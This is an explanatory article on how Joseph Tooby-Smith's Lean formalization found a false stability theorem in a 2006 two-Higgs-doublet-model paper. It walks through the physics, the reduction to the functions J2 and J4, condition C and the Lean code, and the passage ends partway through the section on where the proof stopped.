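# The false stability theorem in a 2006 Higgs physics paper, found by formalizing it in Lean

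## What was found, and the physics and software needed to follow it

The two-Higgs-doublet model (2HDM) adds a second Higgs field to the Standard Model of particle physics. In 2006 the physicists Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model*, which became a standard reference on it. The paper's main theorem on stability gives a test for whether the energy of the two fields has a lower limit. In March 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath showed that the theorem is false. In a borderline class of cases, a model can pass the test although its energy has no lower limit. He found the error while rewriting the paper's argument in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof, and reported it in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026).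 The four physicists accepted the error, and the European Physical Journal C published their *Correction* on 6 July 2026.

Tooby-Smith found the error by accident while trying to add the standard results on the 2HDM to Physlib, a library of physics written in Lean. He recalls the job as "a tick-box exercise". He chose the 2006 paper because other physicists use it as the reference on the subject, and because its argument is close to pure mathematics, which made it seem easier to formalize and more likely to be right. As far as he knows, this was the first non-trivial error found in a physics research paper through formalization. He expects it to have little effect on other work, since many authors test only a part of the energy function that the error does not affect.

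### Higgs fields and their potential

In physics, a field has a value at every point of space and time. The temperature in a room is a simple example, with one number at each point. The Higgs field of the Standard Model has a pair of complex numbers at each point, which is why physicists call it a doublet. Each complex number is made of two real ones, so the doublet has four real numbers per point. Unlike the other fields of the Standard Model, the Higgs field is not zero in empty space. Its constant background value gives mass to the W and Z bosons (the particles that carry the weak nuclear force) and to quarks and electrons.

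The reason for the non-zero value lies in the potential, written V. This is a function that gives the energy density of a Higgs field with the same value everywhere. Empty space is the state of lowest energy, so the field rests where V is lowest. For one doublet, V has a simple form. Let x stand for the squared size of the field, that is, the sum of the squares of its four real numbers. Then

V = ax + bx², with x zero or more.

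Because x is a square, the term ax is the quadratic part of the potential and bx² is the quartic part. In the Standard Model a is negative and b is positive. Close to zero the quadratic part dominates, so V falls as the field grows, but further out the quartic part makes V rise again. The field rests at the lowest point in between, where x = −a/(2b).

The 2HDM has a second doublet, so there are four complex numbers, or eight real ones, at each point. The W and Z bosons absorb three of these eight degrees of freedom when they acquire mass, and the other five appear as Higgs bosons. The Standard Model predicts only one Higgs boson, which experimenters at CERN found in 2012.

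A second doublet often comes with ideas that physicists find attractive on other grounds. Bahl, Carena, Coyle and colleagues (2022), in *New Tools for Dissecting the General 2HDM*, present 2HDMs as the low-energy description of many well-motivated extensions of the Standard Model. Such an extension may contain particles too heavy for present experiments to produce, leaving only the Standard Model with an extra doublet visible at lower energies. The best-known example is supersymmetry, which pairs every known particle with a heavier partner and cannot work with a single doublet. Maniatis and colleagues applied their 2006 results to its minimal version and to one other model. Other physicists study the second doublet because of cosmology. It can change how the Higgs field took on its background value in the early universe, and some explanations of why the universe contains more matter than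 antimatter depend on how abruptly that happened.

The Standard Model's potential has two parameters, a and b. With a second doublet, the most general potential has fourteen real parameters, four in the quadratic part and ten in the quartic part, because the two fields can appear separately and in combination. Many choices of these parameters are physically impossible, so anyone who builds a model of this type needs a way to recognize them.

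### Why the potential must have a lower limit

Here, a potential V is stable if it is bounded from below, meaning that V is never less than some fixed number c, whatever the values of the fields. The number c can be negative and of any size.

Suppose that there is no such c. Then for every configuration of the fields there is another with lower energy, and the theory has no state of lowest energy for empty space to be in. The fields could run off to larger and larger values and release energy without end. The usual calculations fail as well, because physicists treat particles as small ripples around the lowest-energy state, and here there is nothing for them to be ripples around. So a physicist who learns that a set of parameters gives a potential without a lower limit throws those parameters out. (Strictly, V could also have a lower limit that it approaches and never reaches. Stability,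 as just defined, allows this.)

Physicists also use "stability" for something else. Bahl and colleagues list the requirement that V be bounded from below separately from what they call vacuum stability. A potential that is bounded from below may have several dips of different depths, and the universe may be in a shallow one, from which it could one day pass to a deeper one. Vacuum stability concerns that possibility, which is not involved in the 2006 theorem or its error.

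For a single doublet one can settle the matter with school algebra. Take ax + bx² again, for x zero or more, and let a and b be any real numbers. If b is positive, completing the square gives

ax + bx² = b(x + a/(2b))² − a²/(4b).

The squared term is never negative, so the expression never drops below −a²/(4b). With a = −6 and b = 1, the function x² − 6x reaches its lowest value, −9, at x = 3. If b is zero, the function is the straight line ax, which stays at or above zero when a is zero or positive and decreases without limit when a is negative. If b is negative, the function decreases without limit whatever a is, because x² eventually outgrows x. The function therefore has a lower bound exactly when b is positive, or when b is zero and a is at least zero.

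The rule above settles whether V has a lower limit in the Standard Model, but with two doublets it settles this only along one ray at a time. A ray is the set of points reached by choosing values for the four complex numbers and scaling them all up from zero by the same factor. Let x now be the sum of the squares of the eight real numbers that make up the two fields. Along a ray, the quadratic part of V is proportional to x and the quartic part to x², so V again has the form ax + bx² and the rule applies. But a and b vary from ray to ray, and there are infinitely many rays. Maniatis and colleagues built their theorem by applying the rule to every ray and then reducing the result to a finite calculation on the fourteen parameters.

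### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and counterexamples

Tooby-Smith refuted one half of the claim that a condition is both necessary and sufficient for stability. A condition is necessary if every stable potential meets it, and sufficient if every potential that meets it is stable.

For the function ax + bx² to have a lower limit, the condition "b is at least zero" is necessary, since the function has no lower limit when b is negative. The condition is not sufficient, because a = −1 and b = 0 meet it but give −x, which has no lower limit. The condition "b is positive" is sufficient but not necessary, because a = 1 and b = 0 fail it but give x, which never drops below zero. The full rule, "b is positive, or b is zero and a is at least zero", is both necessary and sufficient. Theorists go to some trouble to find a condition of this last kind because only such a condition gives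 the same answer as the original question in every case.

The 2006 theorem claimed that its condition was sufficient for stability, meaning that every potential that meets the condition is stable. A single unstable potential that meets the condition therefore refutes the theorem. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that, in research generally, a failure to find counterexamples does not establish that a proposed law always holds. Physicists could have run the 2006 test on thousands of models and got the right answer each time, even though the theorem was false.

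Maniatis and colleagues had asserted that a condition, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C, is both necessary and sufficient for stability, and their theorem is a reworking of that assertion. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that C is necessary. He also proved in Lean that C is not sufficient, by giving a potential that satisfies it but has no lower limit. A potential that fails C is therefore unstable, but one that satisfies C may be unstable too, so the test does not rule out every unstable potential, as it was meant to.

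Krippendorf and colleagues describe the same discovery more gently, as a stability condition that "turned out to miss edge cases". Mathematically, a theorem about all potentials is false if it fails for one, so missing edge cases makes this theorem false. Physicists may reasonably care whether the failures are edge cases, since an exception need not change any prediction if no model of interest falls under it.

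### What a proof assistant does

A proof in a physics journal mixes prose and formulas. The author leaves out steps that a competent reader can supply, and the referee decides which omissions to worry about. A proof assistant, also known as an interactive theorem prover, is software that checks every step, so a referee doesn't have to make that decision. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the software checks that each step follows from the definitions, results already proved, and a small set of axioms. Writing an argument in this form is called formalizing it.

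Lean is one such system, launched by Leonardo de Moura at Microsoft Research in 2013. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official Lean tutorial, distinguishes programs that search for proofs from programs that verify them. Search programs often give up some reliability for speed. Verification requires a justification for each step "all the way down to basic axioms and rules". Lean is built around verification, with some automatic search to handle the most tedious steps.

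Krippendorf and colleagues give a short example, a proof that kinetic energy is never negative. In Lean, the user first defines a particle as a bundle of a mass, a velocity, and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Including the proof means that nobody can introduce a particle without showing that its mass is positive. The user then defines kinetic energy as half the mass times the velocity squared, and states the theorem that it is at least zero for every particle. The proof takes three short commands. One replaces "kinetic energy" with its formula, another brings in the fact that the mass is positive, and a third, named "positivity", combines that with the fact that a square is never negative. After each command, Lean displays what is left to prove. The kernel, the core program on which everything else relies, then checks the finished proof.

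If the user had forgotten to require a positive mass, the theorem would be false, since a mass of −1 moving at speed 1 would have a kinetic energy of −1/2. Lean would reject any attempted proof. On paper, hardly anybody would write this requirement down. Leaving out a condition is usually harmless, but it causes problems when readers would not have assumed it.

Lean checks the proof, but not whether the statement is the one its author intended. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. A one-line version about Lean's natural numbers can look correct but be false, because those numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Someone who knows the subject still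 has to read the definitions.

### Mathlib and Physlib

Lean users build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers write and review, and can use any of its theorems in their own proofs. Without it, each project would have to start from the axioms, which would make formalizing a research paper infeasible. On 24 September 2026, Mathlib held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors, according to figures that Krippendorf and colleagues collected. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that the library has more than two million lines of code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn.

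Physlib is an attempt to do the same for physics. Tooby-Smith began it in 2024 under the name HepLean, and in *HepLean* (2024) he explained how results from high-energy physics could draw on the mathematics already in Mathlib. The project was later renamed PhysLean, then became Physlib when it merged with a library of quantum information theory. It is far smaller than Mathlib. Tooby-Smith's *Physlib* (2026), a set of slides from November, lists 154,125 lines, over 7,900 theorems and lemmas, and 120 contributors. Human reviewers check both the physics and the quality of the code that goes into the main library.

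Contributors to Physlib choose a starting point, as in a physics paper, and derive results from it, rather than beginning with axioms for the whole of physics. Someone else may later derive that starting point from something more fundamental. For the 2HDM, Tooby-Smith started from two doublets and the general potential with its fourteen parameters, and everything else in the argument had to follow from those.

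Formalization suits some areas of physics better than others. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, observes that most results in theoretical physics rest on arguments that the community trusts without a rigorous proof, and for many of them no such proof is in sight. The stability of the 2HDM is easier to formalize. Given the potential, the problem is to prove whether a polynomial in eight real variables has a lower bound, which requires no experiment or approximation. If the published proof contains a mistake, a formalization has a good chance of finding it.

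### How this differs from a simulation or a chatbot's opinion

A physicist who doubts a stability test might check it numerically, by choosing parameters and computing V for many values of the fields. This can turn up suspicious cases, but it covers only finitely many points, and a lower limit must hold at every point. For example, the function x − 0.000000000001x², in which b is minus one trillionth, rises until x reaches 500 billion and then falls without limit. Samples of x up to a million show only steady growth. With the signs reversed, the same samples show a steady fall, although that function does have a lower limit. The one-variable rule settles both cases in a line of algebra, and a formal proof is algebra of this kind with every step checked.

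Current AI systems are good at mathematics, and a chatbot asked to check a paper may well spot the error. But its answer is a judgment, and anyone who relies on it has to trust the chatbot. Krippendorf and colleagues raise this point about AI systems that review Lean code. A proof that Lean has checked doesn't require readers to trust its author in the same way. If the statement is the intended one and the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it.

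The two technologies therefore work well together, and AI systems now write a lot of Lean. Taylor and a collaborator began formalizing their own papers with language models in February 2026 and had two of them in Lean within a month. In physics, *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens 2026) describes an AI system that worked through a standard textbook on quantum computing and quantum information. The system formalized all but four of the 509 items it set out to cover and corrected 24 mistakes in the book. No person intervened to change the statement of any item.

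Tooby-Smith did the work on the 2HDM in an older style, without extensive use of AI, and people wrote and checked the definitions and statements. He regards this as extra assurance that the Lean code expresses the physics he intended.

### Chronology

The false theorem went uncorrected for almost twenty years. After Tooby-Smith made the error public, the authors sent the journal a correction within six weeks, and the journal published it in just under four months. The correction appeared twenty years to the day after the journal received the original manuscript.

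| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2006 | Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel post their paper as a preprint |
| 6 July 2006 | The European Physical Journal C receives the manuscript |
| 24 October 2006 | The journal publishes the paper online |
| 9 March 2026 | Tooby-Smith posts the paper that reports the error |
| 16 April 2026 | The journal receives the 2006 authors' correction |
| April 2026 | Tooby-Smith posts a revised version of the Lean paper |
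| 15 June 2026 | The journal accepts the correction |
| 6 July 2026 | The journal publishes the correction online |

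## What the 2006 theorem claimed

By 2006 physicists could test the stability of some 2HDMs with a few inequalities, but they had no such test for the general model. The easier models have a symmetry: the potential stays the same when one of the two doublets changes sign. For one such model, Ivanov, Köpke and Mühlleitner (2018), in *Algorithmic Boundedness-From-Below Conditions for Generic Scalar Potentials*, trace the inequalities back to 1978. The quartic part has five terms, with real coefficients Λ1 to Λ5, and it is positive for all non-zero fields exactly when

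Λ1 > 0, Λ2 > 0, Λ3 + 2√(Λ1Λ2) > 0 and Λ3 + Λ4 − |Λ5| + 2√(Λ1Λ2) > 0.

Anyone can check these inequalities with a pocket calculator. To derive them, one separates the overall size of the fields from a few angles and finds the angles at which the quartic part is lowest. The general potential also has terms in which one doublet appears three times and the other once. Ivanov and colleagues explain that the method fails with those terms because the quartic part then combines several functions of the angles with different periods. The review *Theory and phenomenology of two-Higgs-doublet models* (2011) likewise gives simple inequalities when the extra terms are absent but no simple formula for the general case.

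Theorem 1 of *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model* was meant to be a stability test for all fourteen parameters that finishes in a fixed number of steps and accepts exactly the stable choices. Such a test is useful because physicists often explore a model by checking a large number of random parameter choices by computer. Bahl and colleagues, for example, drew 20,000 random sets of quartic parameters at each of several settings to study a requirement other than stability.

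### From eight real numbers to four

The derivation first reduces the number of variables. Gauge transformations, the symmetry behind the electroweak force, mix the two complex numbers inside each doublet, in the same way for both doublets, φ1 and φ2. Two pairs of fields that differ only by such a transformation describe the same physical state, so V must have the same value for both.

V can therefore depend only on products of the fields that gauge transformations leave unchanged. These are the squared sizes |φ1|² and |φ2|², and the product φ1†φ2. To form φ1†φ2, one multiplies each entry of φ2 by the complex conjugate of the matching entry of φ1 and adds the results. It is a complex number, and φ2†φ1 is its conjugate. Maniatis and colleagues arranged the four products in a 2×2 matrix, with the squared sizes on the diagonal, and extracted four real numbers from it:

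K0 = |φ1|² + |φ2|²

K1 = 2 Re(φ1†φ2)

K2 = 2 Im(φ1†φ2)

K3 = |φ1|² − |φ2|²

K0 is the overall size of the fields, the x in the one-variable formula ax + bx². K3 measures how unequal the two doublets are in size, and K1 and K2 measure how far they line up. For example, if φ1 = (1, 0) and φ2 = (i, 1), then |φ1|² = 1, |φ2|² = 2 and φ1†φ2 = i, which gives K0 = 3, K1 = 0, K2 = 2 and K3 = −1.

V has fourteen parameters. Its quadratic part is a sum of multiples of K0, K1, K2 and K3, so it has four coefficients. Its quartic part is a sum of multiples of products of two K's, and it has ten coefficients because there are four squares and six mixed products. In the most common notation, which Bahl and colleagues follow, the same fourteen appear as six real parameters and four complex ones.

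The four K's cannot take arbitrary values. K0 is a sum of squares, so it is at least zero. Multiplying out also gives

K0² − K1² − K2² − K3² = 4(|φ1|²|φ2|² − |φ1†φ2|²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |φ1†φ2| is at most |φ1| times |φ2|, so the right-hand side is never negative and K1² + K2² + K3² ≤ K0². In the example, K1² + K2² + K3² = 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, which is less than K0² = 9.

Conversely, all values of the K's that satisfy both inequalities come from some pair of fields. Otherwise, V might decrease without limit only at values that no fields produce, and a test based on the K's would reject a stable potential. Maniatis and colleagues prove the converse in an appendix by diagonalizing the 2×2 matrix. The fields can also be constructed directly. If K0 + K3 is positive, set p = √((K0 + K3)/2) and take φ1 = (p, 0). Let the first entry of φ2 be (K1 + iK2)/(2p), and choose a real second entry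 that makes |φ2|² equal to (K0 − K3)/2. Such a number exists because K1² + K2² + K3² ≤ K0². If K0 + K3 is zero, then K1 and K2 are also zero, and we can take φ1 = 0 and φ2 = (√K0, 0). This construction recovers the original fields from the K's of the example.

The appendix also shows that two pairs of fields with the same four K's differ only by a gauge transformation. Describing the fields by the four K's instead of eight real numbers therefore loses no information that could affect the energy.

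### One size and one direction

When K0 is zero, both fields vanish and so does V. For every other case, divide K1, K2 and K3 by K0 and call the result k:

k = (K1/K0, K2/K0, K3/K0).

The second inequality becomes |k| ≤ 1, so k lies in a solid ball of radius 1. In the example, k is (0, 2/3, −1/3). Scaling up all the fields by the same factor multiplies every K by the square of that factor and leaves k unchanged. A ray from the origin in the space of fields therefore corresponds to a single point k, with K0 growing from zero along the ray.

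To write V in these terms, collect its coefficients as follows. The quadratic part has a number ξ0 and a vector ξ with three entries. The quartic part has a number η00, a vector η with three entries, and a symmetric 3×3 matrix E with six independent entries. Writing K for the vector (K1, K2, K3), the potential is

V = ξ0K0 + ξ·K + η00K0² + 2K0(η·K) + K·EK,

where the dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added. Replacing K by K0 times k gives

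V = K0·J2(k) + K0²·J4(k),

with

J2(k) = ξ0 + ξ·k

J4(k) = η00 + 2η·k + k·Ek.

For fixed k, this is again the function ax + bx², with x = K0, a = J2(k) and b = J4(k). The original problem concerned a degree-four polynomial in eight real variables. The new one is simpler because J2 is linear and J4 is quadratic in the three coordinates of k, which lies in a ball. There are standard methods for finding the lowest value of a quadratic function on a ball.

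### Strong, weak and marginal stability

The one-variable rule now applies at each k. The potential is unstable if, at any point of the ball, J4 is negative, or J4 is zero and J2 is negative, because V then decreases without limit along the corresponding ray. Maniatis and colleagues divided the remaining potentials according to what happens where J4 is zero.

| Case | J4 on the ball | J2 at the points where J4 is zero | Verdict in 2006 |
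|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | positive everywhere | no such points | stable |
| Weak | never negative, zero somewhere | positive at all of them | stable |
| Marginal | never negative, zero somewhere | never negative, zero at one or more | stable |

All three cases can arise from simple potentials. Suppose the quartic part is (|φ1|² − |φ2|²)², which equals K3². Then J4(k) = k3², which vanishes on the disc k3 = 0 through the middle of the ball. The lowest value of J2 on that disc is ξ0 − √(ξ1² + ξ2²). The potential belongs to the weak case if this value is positive, belongs to the marginal case if it is zero, and is unstable if it is negative. Adding a small positive multiple of K0² to the quartic part would make J4 positive everywhere and put the potential in the strong case, whatever the quadratic part.

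A marginal potential has at least one ray along which J2 and J4 are both zero, so V is zero everywhere on that ray. In the strong and weak cases, V grows without limit as K0 does.

### Why strong stability works

The corrected text of the 2006 paper gives a short proof that every potential in the strong case is stable. The proof relies on compactness, a property of sets like the solid ball, which is bounded and includes its surface. A continuous function on a compact set always reaches a lowest value, but on a ball without its surface it may not. For example, 1 − |k| is positive everywhere inside the ball but gets arbitrarily close to zero near the surface.

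J2 and J4 are continuous, so both have lowest values on the ball. Call them m2 and m4. Since J4 is positive everywhere and reaches m4 somewhere, m4 is positive. K0 is never negative, so for every k

V ≥ K0·m2 + K0²·m4.

Completing the square on the right gives

V ≥ m4(K0 + m2/(2m4))² − m2²/(4m4) ≥ −m2²/(4m4).

The last expression contains neither K0 nor k, so it is a lower limit for V whatever the fields.

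If J4(k) = 4 + 4k1 + |k|² and J2(k) = 6k1, then J4 ≥ (2 − |k|)² because k1 ≥ −|k|. Since |k| ≤ 1, J4 is at least 1 and J2 is at least −6. The proof then gives V ≥ −36/4 = −9. At k = (−1, 0, 0), V = K0² − 6K0, which equals −9 when K0 = 3.

In the weak case J4 is zero somewhere, so m4 is zero and the last step would divide by zero. Splitting the ball in two fixes the proof. The points where J4 is zero form a compact set on which J2 is positive, so J2 has a positive minimum m there. Wherever J2 is at least m/2, both terms of V are nonnegative, so V is too. The rest of the ball, together with its boundary, is a compact set that contains no zero of J4. J4 therefore has a positive minimum there, and the argument for the strong case works.

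Neither argument covers the marginal case, where m is zero too. The points at which J2 is zero or negative then include a zero of J4, so J4 has no positive lowest value on them. At any single k with J4 positive and J2 negative, V still has a lowest value as K0 varies, namely

−J2(k)²/(4J4(k)).

But as k approaches a point where J2 and J4 are both zero, this fraction's numerator and denominator both shrink. Whether V has a lower limit depends on which shrinks faster.

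In some marginal potentials this causes no trouble. With J4(k) = k3² again, let J2(k) = 1 − k1 + k3. Both vanish at k = (1, 0, 0). In terms of the K's, the potential is

V = (K0 − K1) + K3 + K3².

The bracket is never negative, because K1 is at most K0, and K3 + K3² is at least −1/4. V is therefore bounded below. Proving this requires knowing how J2 and J4 behave near the point where they vanish, but the definition of the marginal case refers only to their values at such points.

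### Condition C

The three cases in the table combine into a single requirement, Tooby-Smith's condition C. For every k with |k| ≤ 1,

J4(k) > 0, or J4(k) = 0 and J2(k) ≥ 0.

This condition requires the one-variable rule to hold at every point of the ball. Maniatis and colleagues believed it determines whether V is stable, reasoning that stability depends on how V behaves as K0 goes to infinity, and that J4 and J2 govern this behaviour.

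The theorem holds for potentials in the strong and weak cases, as the two proofs above show. Only a marginal potential can satisfy condition C and still be unstable.

Tooby-Smith explains the appeal of condition C by comparing its logical form with that of the definition of stability. Stability requires that there exist a single lower limit c that works for every field configuration, so a direct check has to find one. Condition C involves neither c nor K0. It requires only that a test hold for all k, and the test at each k depends only on the signs of J4 and J2. Tooby-Smith writes that dropping "there exists" would be "hugely beneficial", since the condition becomes much easier to analyze.

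### Reducing the ball to a short list

The ball still has infinitely many points. Theorem 1 makes it unnecessary to check them all, because a quadratic function can have its lowest value only at certain points, which one can find by solving equations.

J4 takes its lowest value on the ball either strictly inside, where its slope is zero in every direction, or on the surface, where its slope is zero in every direction along the surface. Both kinds of point are called stationary points. If J4 is at least zero at all of them, it is at least zero on the whole ball.

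Strictly inside the ball, zero slope means Ek = −η. On the surface one can use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for finding the extremes of a function under a constraint. One introduces an extra unknown u, multiplies it by the constraint, and looks for points where the slope of

J4(k) + u(1 − |k|²)

is zero. This gives (E − u)k = −η together with |k| = 1, where E − u means that u is subtracted from each diagonal entry of E. The equation for the inside of the ball is the same one with u = 0. So a single formula covers both:

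k(u) = −(E − u)⁻¹η.

Putting k(u) back into the expression with the multiplier produces a function of one variable,

f(u) = u + η00 − η·(E − u)⁻¹η,

whose derivative turns out to be

f′(u) = 1 − |k(u)|².

The derivative shows where k(u) lies. If f′(u) is zero, k(u) is a stationary point on the surface. If f′(0) is positive, k(0) is a stationary point inside the ball. In both cases, the value of J4 at the stationary point is f(u), so there is no need to compute k.

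How many values of u can there be? By mixing the two doublets into new combinations, one can always make E diagonal, with eigenvalues μ1, μ2 and μ3 on the diagonal. The derivative is then

f′(u) = 1 − η1²/(μ1 − u)² − η2²/(μ2 − u)² − η3²/(μ3 − u)².

Multiplying through by the denominators turns f′(u) = 0 into a polynomial equation of degree six, which has at most six solutions. The value u = 0 may add one more.

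The eigenvalues need separate treatment because the formula for k(u) divides by μ1 − u, μ2 − u and μ3 − u. A stationary point with u = μ1 can exist only if η1 is zero, which removes the μ1 term from f. There may then be a whole family of stationary points, such as a circle, all with the same value of J4. An eigenvalue is added to the list if f is finite there and f′ is at least zero. This adds at most three entries, and Maniatis and colleagues conclude that the list has at most ten. The true maximum is seven, because an eigenvalue can be added only when its term is missing from f′, and each missing term removes two possible solutions of f′(u) = 0.

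The strongly stable example from above, J4(k) = 4 + 4k1 + |k|², has η00 = 4 and η = (2, 0, 0), and all three eigenvalues of E are 1. So

f(u) = u + 4 − 4/(1 − u) and f′(u) = 1 − 4/(1 − u)².

The derivative is zero at u = −1 and u = 3. The list excludes u = 0 because f′(0) = −3, and the eigenvalue 1 because f is infinite there. The remaining values, f(−1) = 1 and f(3) = 9, are the lowest and highest values of J4 on the ball. Since both are positive, the potential is stable whatever its quadratic part.

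Maniatis and colleagues illustrate the method with a potential for which f′ has six zeros. Its eigenvalues are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the entries of η are all 0.002, and η00 is 0.05. Here the list also includes u = 0, which gives the lowest value of J4, about 0.049.

If the lowest value of J4 is exactly zero, condition C also requires J2 to be at least zero wherever J4 is zero. The same list suffices for this. J4 is never negative in this situation, so each of its zeros is a lowest point and therefore a stationary point. The value of J2 at k(u) is

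g(u) = ξ0 − ξ·(E − u)⁻¹η.

When u is an eigenvalue, J2 can vary over the stationary points for u, and the relevant value is its greatest lower bound. This bound is g(u) − |ξ⊥|√f′(u), where ξ⊥ is the part of ξ along the eigenvectors for u.

### Theorem 1

The original theorem gave a procedure for classifying a potential's stability. A potential with no quartic part was stable if ξ0 > |ξ|, marginally stable if ξ0 = |ξ|, and unstable if ξ0 < |ξ|. For any other potential, the procedure was to list the u values and compute f at each.

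1. If f(u) was positive for every u on the list, the potential was stable in the strong sense.
2. If f(u) was negative for at least one u, the potential was unstable.
3. If no f(u) was negative but at least one was zero, one computed g(u) for each u with f(u) = 0, or g(u) − |ξ⊥|√f′(u) if u was an eigenvalue. If all the results were positive, the potential was stable in the weak sense. If any was negative, it was unstable. If none was negative but at least one was zero, the potential was marginally stable.

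The potential with J4(k) = k3² illustrates the third step. Here η00 and η are zero, and the eigenvalues of E are 0, 0 and 1, so f(u) = u and f′(u) = 1. The list is 0 and 1, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Since f(0) is zero and 0 is an eigenvalue, one computes g(0) − |ξ⊥|√f′(0), which is ξ0 − √(ξ1² + ξ2²). Looking at the disc directly gave the same expression, and its sign distinguishes the weak case, the marginal case and instability.

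The procedure correctly tests condition C, and the 2026 correction keeps f, g and the list of u values. The mistake was to treat the last outcome of the third step as a form of stability.

The change of variables saves a lot of computation compared with the general method that Ivanov and colleagues developed in 2018. Their method applies to any number of fields and uses generalized eigenvalues to test whether the quartic part is positive. By their formula, a quartic polynomial in n real variables has n·3ⁿ⁻¹ of these eigenvalues, or 17,496 for the eight real variables of the 2HDM. Because the computation grows so quickly, they could run their program only on models whose stability conditions were already known. They credit the 2006 paper with the first algebraic algorithm for the general 2HDM.

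Igor Ivanov published a second finite test within months, in *Minkowski space structure of the Higgs potential in 2HDM* (September 2006). He used the fact that the inequality K1² + K2² + K3² ≤ K0² has the same form as the condition in relativity for an event to be reachable from a given starting point at or below the speed of light. He put the ten quartic parameters into a 4×4 matrix and showed that the quartic part is positive for all non-zero fields if and only if the matrix can be diagonalized by a transformation of the kind used in relativity, one special eigenvalue is positive, and the other three are smaller than it. This test is shorter than Theorem 1, but it covers only stability in the strong sense, whereas Theorem 1 also covered potentials whose quartic part vanishes in some directions, as it does in the minimal supersymmetric model.

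## How the argument was written in Lean, and what the check guarantees

Tooby-Smith did not suspect an error in the 2006 paper when he began. Physlib needed the standard results on the 2HDM, and he expected to copy a correct and fairly easy argument into Lean. Most of the argument is correct. Lean confirmed the steps from the fields to the functions J2 and J4, and one direction of the claim that condition C is equivalent to stability. The other direction cannot be proved because it is false.

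### From the fields to J2 and J4

The code follows the order of the derivation on paper and starts with the fields. Every object in Lean has a type, which works much like a set, and `t : T` means that t is an element of T. Tooby-Smith introduced a type `TwoHiggsDoublet`, whose elements are pairs of Higgs doublets. For an element H, `H.Φ1` and `H.Φ2` are the two doublets.

Types rule out some mistakes before any proof begins. Bertrand Russell introduced them in 1903, after finding a paradox in the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that type theory makes such a construction a syntax error. Similarly, Lean reports an error if someone gives the 2HDM potential a direction k where it needs a pair of doublets.

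The Lean code next defines the products of the fields, held in a 2×2 matrix that mathematicians call a Gram matrix. Tooby-Smith calls K0, K1, K2 and K3 together the Gram vector. The type `PotentialParameters` holds the potential's fourteen parameters, and `potential P H` is the value of the potential V for parameters P and fields H.

After defining stability, Tooby-Smith simplified it in two steps. The first replaces the fields by the Gram vector K. A potential is stable exactly when some number c lies below V for all K with K0 ≥ 0 and K1² + K2² + K3² ≤ K0². The proof needs both halves of the earlier result, that every pair of fields gives a K that satisfies these inequalities and that every K that satisfies them comes from some pair of fields. A careless author could forget the second half on paper, but the Lean proof would be incomplete without it.

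The second step introduces J2 and J4, under the names `massTermReduced` and `quarticTermReduced`. (Physicists often call the quadratic part of a potential its mass term.) Stability now means that there is a c with

K0·J2(k) + K0²·J4(k) ≥ c

for every K0 ≥ 0 and every k in the solid ball. The proof has to treat K0 = 0 separately, since k comes from dividing by K0. Up to this point the 2006 argument is sound.

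### What a person has to choose

Tooby-Smith's paper prints the Lean code in numbered pieces and marks five of them as inputs. Input 1 describes the two doublets, inputs 10 and 11 describe the potential and its parameters, input 16 defines "stable", and input 23 lists the parameters of the counterexample. A person has to choose these inputs, and Lean then checks the results that follow from them.

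No software can check whether its input matches what a physicist meant. If one term of the potential had the wrong sign, Lean would report no error, and the later theorems would be true, but about the wrong expression.

Some of the results serve as tests of the inputs, though. For the parameters in input 23, Lean confirmed that

V = 2 Im(φ1†φ2) + |φ1 − φ2|⁴.

The quartic terms combine into this fourth power only if each has the right sign and numerical factor, which a reader can check by multiplying the expression out on paper. The disproof would also hold under a change of convention, because it requires only that some choice of parameters gives an unstable potential that satisfies condition C. Using the opposite sign for a parameter changes how the potentials are labelled but not which potentials are in the collection, so the counterexample is still among them.

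Input 23 is less risky than the other four because Lean checks that its parameters do what Tooby-Smith claims. If he had chosen them badly, he could not have completed the proof.

J2 and J4 are also definitions, although he does not list them among the inputs. Each takes only a few lines of code, and a reader can compare J2 with the formula ξ0 + ξ·k and J4 with η00 + 2η·k + k·Ek.

### Reading the definition of stability

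Input 16 is short enough to show whole:

```
def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

The word `def` begins a definition, and the name follows. The brackets contain what the definition applies to, a set of parameters P. The colon and `Prop` mean that the result is a proposition, something true or false, rather than, for example, a number or a vector. The content of the definition comes after `:=`.

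On the second line, `∃` means "there exists" and `∀` means "for all". `ℝ` stands for the real numbers, so `c : ℝ` means that c is a real number. The whole line means that there is a real number c such that, for every pair of doublets H, the potential at H is at least c, which is the definition of "bounded from below".

Because `∃ c` comes before `∀ H`, the same c has to work for all fields. If the order were reversed, the line would read "for every H there is a c with c ≤ V". Lean would accept that as a definition too, but every potential would then count as stable, since one can take c to be the value of V at H.

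### Where the proof stopped

The 2006 paper claims that a potential is stable if and only if it satisfies condition C, so a proof in Lean has to show both that stability implies C and that C implies stability.

Proving that stability implies condition C is straightforward. Tooby-Smith proved a lemma for each part of the condition. If a potential is stable, then J4 is nonnegative everywhere in the ball, and J2 is nonnegative wherever J4 is zero. Both lemmas follow from the rule for ax + bx² on a single ray.

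To prove the other direction in Lean, one assumes condition C, supplies a number c, and then shows that it works for every k and every K0. Condition C gives a lower limit for each k, but in the marginal case these limits can become arbitrarily low as k varies over the ball, so there may be no single c to supply.

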